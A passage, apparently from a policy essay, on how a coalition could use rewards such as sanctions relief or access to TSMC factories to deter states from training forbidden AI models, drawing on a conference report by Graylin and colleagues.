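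A coalition could also reward a state for joining. In the conference report by Graylin and colleagues, Chinese contacts most wanted Washington to remove companies from sanctions and export-control lists, and they considered access to TSMC's factories a more realistic request than EUV machines. If a holdout would lose such an offer by training a forbidden model, the loss counts towards R just as a sanction does, and the coalition doesn't have to attack anyone. But the state must believe that it will receive the reward, and Graylin's contacts, though willing to cooperate, doubted that the United States would keep its word.
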